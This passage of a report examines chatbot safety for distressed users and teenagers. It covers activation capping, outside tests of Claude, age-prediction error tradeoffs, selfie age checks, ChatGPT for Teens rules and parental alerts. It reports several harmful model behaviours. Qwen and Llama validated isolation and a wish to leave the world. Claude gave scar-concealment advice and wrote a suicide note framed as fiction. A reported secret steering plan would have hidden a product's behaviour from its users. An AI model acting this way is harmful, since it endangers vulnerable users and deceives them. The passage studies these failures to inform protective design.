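For conversations about mental health, the evidence consists of a few case studies. In one, a user said their family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Qwen promised lasting companionship to someone who was cutting off everyone else, and missed a possible reference to suicide. Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the models encouraged contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. Llama also remained supportive, which suggests that capping might avoid some of the coldness that people disliked in the reminder.

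These examples show that the method can change a dangerous reply, but not how often it does. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the new replies were the best possible. They also note that none of the models they tested was among the most capable or used extended reasoning, and that a single linear direction probably cannot capture everything about the assistant persona.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined the same eight layers of Qwen and found that floors based on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English floor, capping would alter even its ordinary replies. If that state lies far above the floor, the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect. A developer would have to measure the range for each language separately.

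There is no public sign that any chatbot uses activation capping. Lu and colleagues say that getting it to work in products is an open problem. They also suggest that developers could use the axis only to monitor a model, by tracking the model's projection onto it during a conversation and treating a fall as a warning. Anthropic lists "real-time probes" among its production safeguards in the September 2026 card. Probes usually read a model's activations without changing them, so these would be closer to monitoring than to capping.

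Anthropic has at least planned to change a model's internal state in a product, but for another purpose. According to *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary from June 2026, the company announced that it would secretly use steering in a narrow set of cases to avoid helping people develop rival AI models. After a strong backlash, it switched within 48 hours to openly sending these requests to an older model. A developer that used capping to protect distressed users would have a better justification, but it would still have to decide whether to tell them.

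### How Claude treated teenage testers

Anthropic's tests measure behaviour within one conversation, which is where outside testers found Claude strongest. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in March, used Claude's website and app between January and 25 February, posing as users aged 13 to 17. They had to give false ages to open accounts because Claude is for adults only. They tried free and paid accounts, with memory on and off, and used no tricks beyond what a typical teenager might attempt.

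Within a single chat, Claude handled crises well. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused to get help, it kept pointing to real-world help and did not change the subject. It also connected later, harmless-looking questions with earlier signs of distress. A panel let users call or text the 988 crisis line from the app. Anthropic had explained in December that a classifier, not the chat model, triggers such panels.

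The testers saw this success in the product as people use it, with the system prompt in place. Opus 4.6, one of the models available to the testers, had passed only 64 percent of multi-turn self-harm conversations in the April results. The difference may be due to the system prompt, but the testers also used different conversations and did not publish failure rates.

Much of the protection disappeared when a tester opened a new chat. In one example, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to a tester who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, then answered the same question in a new chat. Turning on memory did not solve the problem, because Claude remembered some things between chats but had gaps on safety topics. Common Sense Media reported that the failure occurred consistently across testers and conditions.

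Neither a better reminder nor activation capping would fix this, because in the new chat Claude had not drifted from its normal behaviour and had no earlier text to interpret. OpenAI designed its safety summaries to fill this gap. Claude did keep a profile of each user, which users could read, correct and delete, unlike OpenAI's summaries. This control protects privacy but lets a teenager remove information that would have made Claude's replies more cautious.

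Claude also failed within single chats. It sometimes gave a warning and then provided the information it had warned about. When a tester asked how to hide scars, it gave detailed advice before asking whether the scars came from self-harm. It wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story. It also tended to end replies with a question, which Common Sense Media considered a mistake when someone needed to leave the chat and speak to a person who could help.

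Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Its testers found that Claude often but not always asked their age before discussing sensitive subjects, and that it kept talking to them even after strong evidence that they were minors. If Claude had begun to treat a tester as a probable teenager, starting a new chat removed the resulting restrictions.

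## Age prediction: deciding which users are teenagers

To apply special rules to teenagers, a developer must first work out which users are teenagers. The simplest method is to ask for a birth date at sign-up, but anyone can lie, as Common Sense Media's testers did to open their Claude accounts. *Youth protection*, from heise online, pointed out that before OpenAI introduced age prediction, ChatGPT's measures for adolescents did nothing for those who lied about their age or did not log in. OpenAI did, however, block replies more strictly for people who had not logged in.

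Companies often hold evidence of a user's age besides the age the user declares. Georgetown Law (2025) examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and identified age-related data in network traffic as one source. Such evidence matters legally in Colorado, where platforms have extra duties if they know, or willfully disregard, that a user is under 18.

The Australian Government, which published a trial of more than 60 age-checking technologies in 2025, distinguishes three methods. Age verification compares a person with a document, age estimation uses physical features such as the face, and age inference uses information a company already has. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* notes that OpenAI's "age prediction" is a form of inference, similar to YouTube's system. OpenAI uses selfies and identity documents mainly to correct wrong age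 predictions.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI announced its age-prediction plan on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raine lawsuit. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. OpenAI began the rollout on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union within weeks.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal.

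None of these signals is strong alone. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so even a three-year-old account could belong to a 17-year-old. But several weak signals can add up. If one user in ten is a minor, the odds that a given user is a minor are 1 to 9. If a lull during school hours is three times as common among minors as among adults, it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 percent probability. If questions about school exams are four times as common among minors, they raise the odds further to 12 to 9, or 57 percent. (These ratios are invented.) But the multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, and a secondary-school teacher might show both because of their job.

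When the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to its teen version, which restricts content such as romantic role play and graphic violence. It can do this even if the user gave an adult birth date and has used the adult version for months. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can do so by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document through Persona, an outside company. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

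OpenAI also promised to default to the teen version when it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. How much this protects teenagers depends on what OpenAI counts as unsure. A new account has almost no history, so a strict reading of the promise would start nearly every new user in the teen version. OpenAI has not described doing that. In an outside test described by Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, accounts registered to adults never moved to teen mode.

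### What each kind of mistake costs

An age prediction system can miss a minor or mistake an adult for one, and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If 100,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, a system that identifies 88 percent of the minors and misclassifies 5 percent of the adults would miss 12,000 minors and put 45,000 adults in teen mode. About a third of the 133,000 accounts it flagged would belong to adults.

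The table shows what happens when the developer moves the threshold without improving the system. The figures are illustrative and assume that the system scores every account, and that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Minors caught | Adults misjudged | Minors missed | Adults in teen mode | Share of flagged users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
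| 75% | 1.6% | 25,000 | 14,400 | 16% |
| 88% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 95% | 12% | 5,000 | 108,000 | 53% |
| 99% | 31% | 1,000 | 280,000 | 74% |

As the share of minors caught rises, each additional minor caught means placing more adults in teen mode. Raising the share from 75 to 88 percent puts about two more adults in teen mode for every extra minor caught, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent puts 43 more there.

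There is still a good argument for accepting that many adults will be mistaken for teenagers. An adult in teen mode has a reason to complain and a way to fix the mistake, but a teenager mistaken for an adult is unlikely to report it. The argument is weaker for adults who have no suitable document or do not want to share an image of their face. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had put several paying adult subscribers in teen mode, and that some resented having to supply more personal data to correct the mistake.

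OpenAI has not published its error rates, but The Wall Street Journal obtained one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have given about 12 million of them the adult version. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

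The 12 percent error rate does not show how good the system is unless we also know how often it mistakes adults for minors, because a system that put everybody in teen mode would miss no minors. It is also unclear which minors OpenAI counted. Those who give their true age go into the teen version automatically. If they made up half of the minors in the calculation, a 12 percent error rate overall would mean 24 percent among those who lied, the group OpenAI built the system for.

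The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but in early March 2026 it postponed the feature indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Its wellbeing advisers had warned that minors would find ways to reach it. Age prediction makes it easier for OpenAI to loosen the rules for adults, but looser rules make the same error rate more harmful.

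### Judging age from the conversation alone

Usage patterns take time to build up, and a chatbot embedded in another company's website may have no account data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested whether a model could recognise minors from the text of one conversation.

Much of the difficulty is working out whom a clue describes. "The exam is on Friday and I'm not sleeping" could come from a pupil, a nurse studying for a qualification or a parent quoting a child. Zhang and colleagues instructed their system to attribute each clue to a particular person and support its decision with a passage from the conversation. A second model studied the system's mistakes and proposed changes to these instructions. Software kept a change only if it passed a set of checks, including one that overall accuracy in spotting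 minors had not fallen.

They tested the system on 1,665 artificial conversations in Chinese, half of them from minors, in which nobody stated their age directly. It caught 90 percent of the minors, and 94 percent of the users it flagged were minors. The same underlying model with ordinary instructions caught 88 percent of the minors, but only 83 percent of the users it flagged were minors.

Those percentages would be much lower on a real service, where most users are adults. The test results imply that the full system mistook about 6 percent of adults for minors, and the simpler one about 18 percent. Among the million accounts in the earlier example, the full system would flag about 56,000 adults and the simpler one about 161,000. Only about 62 percent of the people flagged by the full system would be minors, compared with about 35 percent for the simpler one. But Zhang and colleagues chose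 adult conversations that closely resembled those of teenagers, so both systems might misjudge fewer adults in ordinary use.

People find the task hard too. Fifty adult readers judged 40 of the conversations, most of them chosen to be difficult, and were right 73 percent of the time on average. On the borderline cases they were right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Human review would therefore not reliably correct such a system, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend keeping it available for uncertain cases, along with a right of appeal. They also advise against basing high-stakes automated actions on the age prediction alone.

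### Checking a face

An adult misclassified as a teenager can usually fix the error fastest by taking a selfie, which replaces a guess based on behaviour with one based on appearance. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age estimation software on about eleven million official photographs, and NIST has since added results for newer products.

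As of August 2025, the products' average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photographs taken in immigration offices. The latest version from Yoti, which checks ages for Anthropic, had an average error of 3.3 years on those photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border, which are closer to selfies. Software with errors of this size cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Biometric Update reported that Australia's trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit.

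A company can reduce the risk by setting a threshold well above 18 and requiring anyone who looks younger than that to prove their age another way. The table shows Hanaoka and colleagues' results for one of the more accurate products, from the French company Idemia. The minors are aged 13 to 17, with more weight on the older ones, and the adults are 18 to 71, with every age weighted equally. The last column is a calculation of how many adults perfect software would turn away.

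| Age a face must appear to be | Minors who pass | Adults turned away | Adults turned away by perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | Under 0.05% | 25.0% | 24.1% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so the inconvenience comes mainly from the safety margin and would remain even if the software were perfect. It falls mostly on young adults. With a limit of 25, perfect software would turn away everyone aged 18 to 24, who are also the adults a chatbot is most likely to mistake for teenagers.

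The software also makes more errors for some groups than for others. Yoti's latest version classified 5 to 12 percent of 17-year-old girls from East Africa, East Asia and Eastern Europe as at least 25, compared with 0.6 to 2 percent of boys from the same regions. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that such gaps were shrinking among the newest products.

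The August 2025 results do not include Persona, which both OpenAI and Character.AI use. They also leave out live sessions, make-up and disguises, so a determined teenager might pass as an adult more often than the figures suggest. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page says how old a face must look to pass.

Wrongly passing a minor in the selfie check matters more on ChatGPT because OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age, so later signs that they are a minor would not move them back to the teenage version. If all 88,000 minors caught in the example above tried a selfie and 5 percent passed, another 4,400 would reach the adult version. That is far fewer than the 12,000 the system missed at the start, so better prediction would probably protect more teenagers than a stricter selfie check.

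### Claude and Character.AI

Anthropic and Character.AI use similar checks but do different things with the result.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 | 18 for open-ended chat |
| What prompts a flag | Account data, usage and general topics | Signs that a user may be a minor | Account data, activity, choice of characters and outside data |
| Effect of a flag | Teen version | Account disabled | Loss of open-ended chat |
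| Ways to appeal | Selfie or identity document, through Persona | Selfie, identity document or Yoti's app | Selfie, then a document if that fails, through Persona |
| When the checking company deletes documents | Within 7 days | As soon as it has checked the age | After a week |

Claude's users must confirm that they are adults when they sign up. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers flag users who say in a conversation that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. In March 2026, Common Sense Media still described the age limit as relying on self-reported age.

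According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, by late 2026 the company was disabling accounts that showed "indicators of minor activity" and restoring them if the user passed a check. Anthropic does not specify there whether it is using the subtler classifier, and it gives no error rates on that page or in its December announcement.

Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to avoid flagging adults. An adult misclassified as a teenager on ChatGPT can still use the teen version for schoolwork or coding, but one misclassified as a minor on Claude loses access until they pass a check. If Anthropic therefore sets a higher threshold for flagging users, it will miss more minors, who will be using a product with no teen version to fall back on. The adults-only rule is simpler to state than OpenAI's policy, but it makes both kinds of mistake more harmful. The rule also does not cover products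 that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic (2026) suggests age verification as one possible safeguard for companies that serve minors, which leaves the check to them.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced age checks and said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company's own model estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they talk to, according to a Verge report reproduced in TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. This signal isn't available to a general chatbot, but it probably also leads the model to mistake adults who like stories set in schools for teenagers.

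Child safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that on the day the ban was due to take full effect, the checks were still limited to the United States, and some adults there had never seen one. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a wider rollout early that year and repeated complaints from young-looking adults who had lost access. The post doesn't include a count of the complaints, but they are what we would expect from NIST's results.

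### Privacy against protection

On the day OpenAI announced age prediction, Sam Altman explained the company's priorities in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He named three principles that conflict: privacy, freedom for adults to use ChatGPT as they wish, and the protection of teenagers. For teenagers, he ranked safety above privacy and freedom because the technology is new and powerful and "minors need significant protection". He called identity checks a worthwhile privacy compromise for adults.

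In the same essay, Altman compared conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and argued that they deserve similar legal protection. That makes the compromise harder to accept, because the system may estimate a person's age from the topics of these conversations. Biometric Update's article on the rollout objected that such a system gathers ever more data about how people use ChatGPT, supposedly to protect the young but also to improve the age-prediction model. The extra data also has some benefit for privacy, because better predictions would mean fewer adults having to show ID.

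Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona instead, if OpenAI offers verification on their account, but this means giving up a different kind of privacy. They can also email an objection. OpenAI tells users which age category they are in, and those it has misclassified can prove their age through verification. However, its help page describes no way to see which signals led to the result, so users cannot correct the inference behind it.

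Anthropic faced similar objections when it changed its privacy policy. Techzine reported that from 8 July 2026 the policy allowed the company to ask consumer users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances", which it did not define. Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* that some people saw the change as the start of a much less anonymous internet.

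Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic receives the selfie or document. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, while Yoti gives Anthropic only a pass or a fail. Persona and Yoti do handle the images, and the longer they keep them, the more a breach could expose. If 100,000 people a day verified their age, a seven-day limit could leave up to 700,000 people's images in storage at once, whereas immediate deletion would leave very few.

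According to Biometric Update, an interim report from Australia's trial found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. The trial's assessors warned that collecting and keeping data unnecessarily could increase the risk of privacy breaches. After a child's death, such records could help establish whether a company had checked the child's age properly, but they would also contain information about many adults who had only used a chatbot.

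Altman ranks teenagers' safety above their privacy, but much of the burden falls on adults. If ChatGPT mistook 5 percent of its roughly 800 million adult users for teenagers, 40 million adults would have to accept teen mode's restrictions or prove their age. That would be easier to justify if the teen version were substantially safer than the one it replaces.

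## ChatGPT for Teens: behaviour rules, parental controls and alerts

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI relaunched its teen version as ChatGPT for Teens, with more alerts for parents and tighter limits on how human the chatbot may sound. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teen version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if age prediction puts them under 18.

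ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of ChatGPT rather than a separate product, according to Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a commentary published by Common Sense Media. Teenagers get replies from the same models as adults, but the models follow stricter rules for them. The software around the models also filters out some sensitive content and adds features such as a warning about uploading private images. For now, teenagers see no advertising on any plan, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. Much of the launch concerned schoolwork. A study mode guides pupils through a problem, and a reminder steers them towards that mode when they seem to want a ready-made answer.

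OpenAI built up the teen version over about eleven months. In September 2025, many of the protections depended on parents. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explained that teenagers who linked their account to a parent's would see less graphic content, fewer viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, and less sexual, romantic or violent role play. Age prediction later extended similar limits to teenagers without a linked parent. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as saying the August launch aimed to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls".

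### The rules for users under 18

OpenAI added a section on users under 18 to its Model Spec on 18 December 2025, after showing an early draft to the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind the section: the model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage them to find support offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations.

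The table combines the December rules, as summarised in that post and in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, with those from the August launch. The wording on role play follows a CDO Magazine report.

| Subject | What the model should do with a user aged 13 to 17 | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and sex | Avoid immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy and first-person sexual role play, even if nothing is graphic | December 2025 |
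| Violence | Avoid first-person violent role play, even if nothing is graphic | December 2025 |
| Eating and body image | Take extra care | December 2025 |
| Dangerous activities and drugs | Refuse to take part and offer safer alternatives | December 2025 |
| Secrets | Refuse to help conceal harm | December 2025 |
| Serious risk | Encourage the user to involve a parent or another trusted adult, and urge contact with emergency services if the danger is imminent | December 2025 |
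| Romantic language | Avoid it, in role play or outside it | August 2026 |
| Feelings and consciousness | Never imply that it has either | August 2026 |
| Emotional dependence | Do nothing to encourage it | August 2026 |

The role-play rules apply to first-person role play, which makes them narrower than a ban on subjects. In first-person role play, the chatbot speaks as a character and the user is part of the scene, so it might write "I draw my sword and turn on you". The rules seem to allow a teenager to get help with a short story about a battle. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is immersion, but a long story can gradually become first-person role play as the user starts to speak for one of the characters.

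The rule on feelings also covers non-romantic remarks. For example, "I was looking forward to hearing from you" would break it, because it implies that the chatbot waits and hopes. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that her team had reviewed the cues from a model that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it.

Torney and Radesky point to a possible conflict with another part of the launch. Teenagers can choose a "friendly" style for ChatGPT and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm, and these options were available even on a test account with parental controls switched on. OpenAI presents them as a way to make ChatGPT feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. But a teenager could become attached to a warm chatbot even if it never claims to feel anything. Testers can easily check what a chatbot says about itself,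 but they would have to follow real users over time to find out whether its tone encourages attachment.

The rule on secrets addresses a danger raised in the Raine lawsuit and seen in Common Sense Media's 2025 test, in which ChatGPT recommended products for concealing signs of self-harm. The rule covers only secrets about harm, so it gives the model no reason to press a gay teenager to come out to their parents or to object to a private diary. Cases that involve both kinds of secret are harder, for example when a teenager is hiding a relationship with someone who hits them. The model would then have to encourage the teenager to tell someone about the violence without insisting that they reveal everything else.

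Some of these rules strengthen ones that already applied to adults. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world relationships to the Model Spec. The section discourages language that could make any user more isolated or more reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can override it. A model can still break the under-18 rules, as it can the rest of the Model Spec.

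### How the same request can get two replies

A user might write, "I'd like to look leaner by the summer. Can you help?" The request is mild, and most people who send it are in no danger. If the user is an adult, ChatGPT could reasonably suggest a moderate meal and exercise plan, ask about a target weight and advise seeing a doctor first if they have a medical condition.

Under the teen rules, a good reply would leave out the target weight. It could talk about regular meals, sleep and getting stronger, ask what had prompted the wish, and suggest talking to a parent, doctor or coach. If the teenager then wanted help to keep their parents from noticing missed meals, the model should refuse and encourage them to tell an adult what was going on. (These replies are illustrations based on the rules, not actual output.)

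This caution also means that a 17-year-old rower with a sensible training plan would get vaguer advice than an 18-year-old teammate, as would an adult whom ChatGPT had mistaken for a teenager. A vague answer does little harm when the question is about summer fitness, but it can leave a teenager less safe when the question is about contraception or an abusive partner. OpenAI has committed not to talk down to teenagers, which should discourage vague answers, but it also ranks safety above its other goals.

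The model needs some indication of the user's age group before it can apply the stricter rules. *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists different model instructions for adults and teenagers, so the age group probably reaches the model through its context. If it appears only at the start, it could lose influence in a long chat, as other early instructions do. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the teen rules after the main training run, and says this makes the model apply them more consistently. That should help, but the model still has to take the user's age into account after several hundred messages.

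### Gemini and Meta AI

Meta changed its rules for minors in 2025 under heavy criticism. Reuters had reported, as Futurism recounted, that internal company documents allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with young users. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta removed the passages that permitted romantic interactions with children. It also announced measures it called temporary. It would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation and discussions of self-harm with minors, and keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users designed for sexual role play. It later paused teenagers' access to its AI characters.

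In November 2025 Meta told Futurism that it trained its AI not to have age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help. OpenAI's rules cover more than Meta's statement, including emotional dependence, claims to have feelings and requests to hide harm. A rule about eating disorders fails if the model identifies a possible disorder but then dismisses it too easily, as Meta AI did in Common Sense Media's test. Meta objected that the test predated important updates, so the result may not describe its current product.

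Google has much more evidence than OpenAI for identifying teenagers. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* reported that in 2025 Google was testing models in the United States that estimate whether someone is under 18 from their search history, YouTube viewing and account age. These records could cover years of behaviour for someone who has just started using a chatbot, while OpenAI might have only a few chats. This approach also uses what people searched for and watched to decide how a chatbot should treat them. Better identification would not have prevented Gemini's failure with the sleepless tester in the Common Sense Media test, because Gemini responded to the warning sign before it offered the exam plan.

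### What a parent can control

Either a parent or a teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the other has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent or guardian can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one adult at a time. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice conversations, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's chats for training. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see these settings but not change them.

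Linking a parent's account to a teenager's turns on safety alerts and a filter for sensitive content but leaves most other settings unchanged. Voice, images and training on the teenager's chats are on by default, as is memory in most places, while quiet hours are off. A parent who links the accounts and never opens the settings page therefore gets alerts but few restrictions. Parents may be able to turn off the filter, but doing so doesn't make the account an adult one or remove the other teen protections.

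A parent might turn off ChatGPT's memory for privacy, but OpenAI argues that information from earlier conversations can help the chatbot avoid reinforcing harmful patterns and respond better when a young person needs help. Turning memory off should not disable safety summaries, which OpenAI keeps separately, but the chatbot would lose ordinary details that might give context for what a teenager was going through.

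Eligible teenagers in the United States can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health and supported medical records. The feature is on by default, but a linked parent can turn it off, and teenagers have to connect each source themselves. Apple Health can hold records of weight and exercise, which could help the chatbot detect a worrying change but could also give a teenager with an eating disorder more numbers to discuss with it.

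### How an alert reaches a parent

The alerts first covered self-harm, in September 2025. OpenAI added alerts about violence in July 2026, after consulting experts including Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI, 2026). It added alerts about disordered eating with the August launch.

| Concern | What can lead to an alert | Human review beforehand |
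|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Reviewers identify a serious concern | Yes |
| Disordered eating | Reviewers identify behaviour that could signal a health concern | Yes |
| Violence | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violent acts | The process may differ |

The eating alerts extend a system that had focused on suicide. Common Sense Media (2025) had criticised the industry for that focus, noting that about 20 percent of young people have a diagnosed mental health condition. The eating alerts cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

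If a teenager with a linked account writes that they are thinking about hurting themselves, automated systems first have to flag the message as a possible sign of danger. A trained reviewer then examines the case. If the reviewer finds a serious concern, the parent may receive an email, text message or phone notification, depending on their contact details and preferences.

The alert briefly describes the type of concern and, when available, points to sources of support. It doesn't quote the chat or include a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide one either. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help the teenager contact someone they trust, a professional or a helpline.

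OpenAI's help page gives no target time for sending alerts. It warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, and that it can take a few hours after two people link their accounts before the system can send alerts. Torney and Radesky want to know how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. They argue that alerts that come too rarely or too slowly could give parents a false sense of safety. A delay of a few hours may matter little when a teenager has been skipping meals for weeks, but it could be fatal when someone is in immediate danger.

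Human review reduces false alarms but adds to the delay. OpenAI accepted from the start that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and considered that better than staying silent.

The number of families who link their accounts could limit the system even more. Suppose a fifth of teenagers have linked accounts, the classifier detects 80 percent of serious cases, and reviewers pass on 90 percent of those. Alerts would then go out for about 14 percent of teenagers in serious danger. Perfect detection and review would raise this only to 20 percent, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to about 29 percent. The calculation assumes that teenagers in danger are as likely as others to have a linked parent, which is optimistic if trouble at home contributes to their distress. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls on social media fail to help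 most families because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the alerts then stop. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, and the parent gets a notice then too. If a 15-year-old passed a selfie check as an adult, that notice would let the parent know that the system had made a mistake.

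### Privacy and unsafe homes

OpenAI says it shares so little to protect the teenager's privacy. Sharing more could also prevent alerts, because teenagers who expected their parents to read everything might stop confiding in the chatbot or open an account their parents didn't know about. A transcript could reveal matters unrelated to the danger, such as a friend's pregnancy or the teenager's sexuality.

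But the parent has to act on very little information. A message about a serious self-harm concern may not show whether the teenager described a plan for that night or a feeling that had lasted for months. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having reviewers say how urgent the case seemed, which they could do without quoting the chat.

Parental alerts can put a teenager at risk if the parent is abusive. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about hurting herself after her father hits her, and he is the linked adult, the alert goes to him. It doesn't include the transcript, so he doesn't see what she wrote about him, but he learns that she has been talking about self-harm and may guess the rest. She could unlink the account beforehand, but he would be notified of that too. A teenager has to agree to the link, but a controlling parent could easily insist on it.

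OpenAI's help page describes no way for a teenager to have alerts sent to a different adult, or for reviewers to withhold an alert when a chat suggests abuse. But it says alerts "may" go out, which leaves reviewers some discretion. The obvious alternative to alerting an abusive parent is to contact emergency services. When the alerts began, OpenAI was still working out when to do that. Its example was an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent, which would not cover a dangerous parent who was easy to reach.

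In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to choose an emergency contact, with parental oversight. This could help in such cases, because an aunt or a school counsellor might then receive the alert. The contact feature OpenAI has since released is only for adults.

### The trusted contact for adults

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults an alert system based on the one for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes it as an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. The minimum age is 18, or 19 in South Korea. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026), the user can name one person, who must be an adult and has a week to accept the invitation. If that person declines, the user can choose someone else.

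When automated systems detect a possible crisis, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Human reviewers then decide whether to send a notification, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults*. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental health care.

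Adults therefore choose who will hear about a crisis and get a chance to speak to that person first. OpenAI's help page for parents describes no warning to teenagers before a parent is alerted. A warning could lead a teenager to stop talking or to unlink the account before the alert went out. But it would also let a frightened teenager tell the parent in their own words, or give one in an unsafe home time to find another adult.

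### OpenAI's own tests for under-18s

OpenAI began publishing tests for users under 18 in August 2026, in an update to its GPT-5.6 system card. It runs all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning level available in the product, because that is how most people use ChatGPT. Testing a slower, more careful mode would inflate the results, and few teenagers would see that mode.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra compares how well it and GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the standards for teenagers in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods together with dangerous activities. Astra did better in all six, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The improvement on eating disorders is encouraging because outside researchers had found protection there much weaker than for suicide.

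Like OpenAI's other hard tests, these draw on challenging real conversations, so the scores do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI says the tests check whether a model keeps to the limits and avoids risky replies. A model may therefore score well by refusing too readily, for example when a 14-year-old asks an ordinary question about puberty. OpenAI tests for needless refusals separately, but a score specific to teenagers would show whether the stricter rules make ChatGPT less useful to them.

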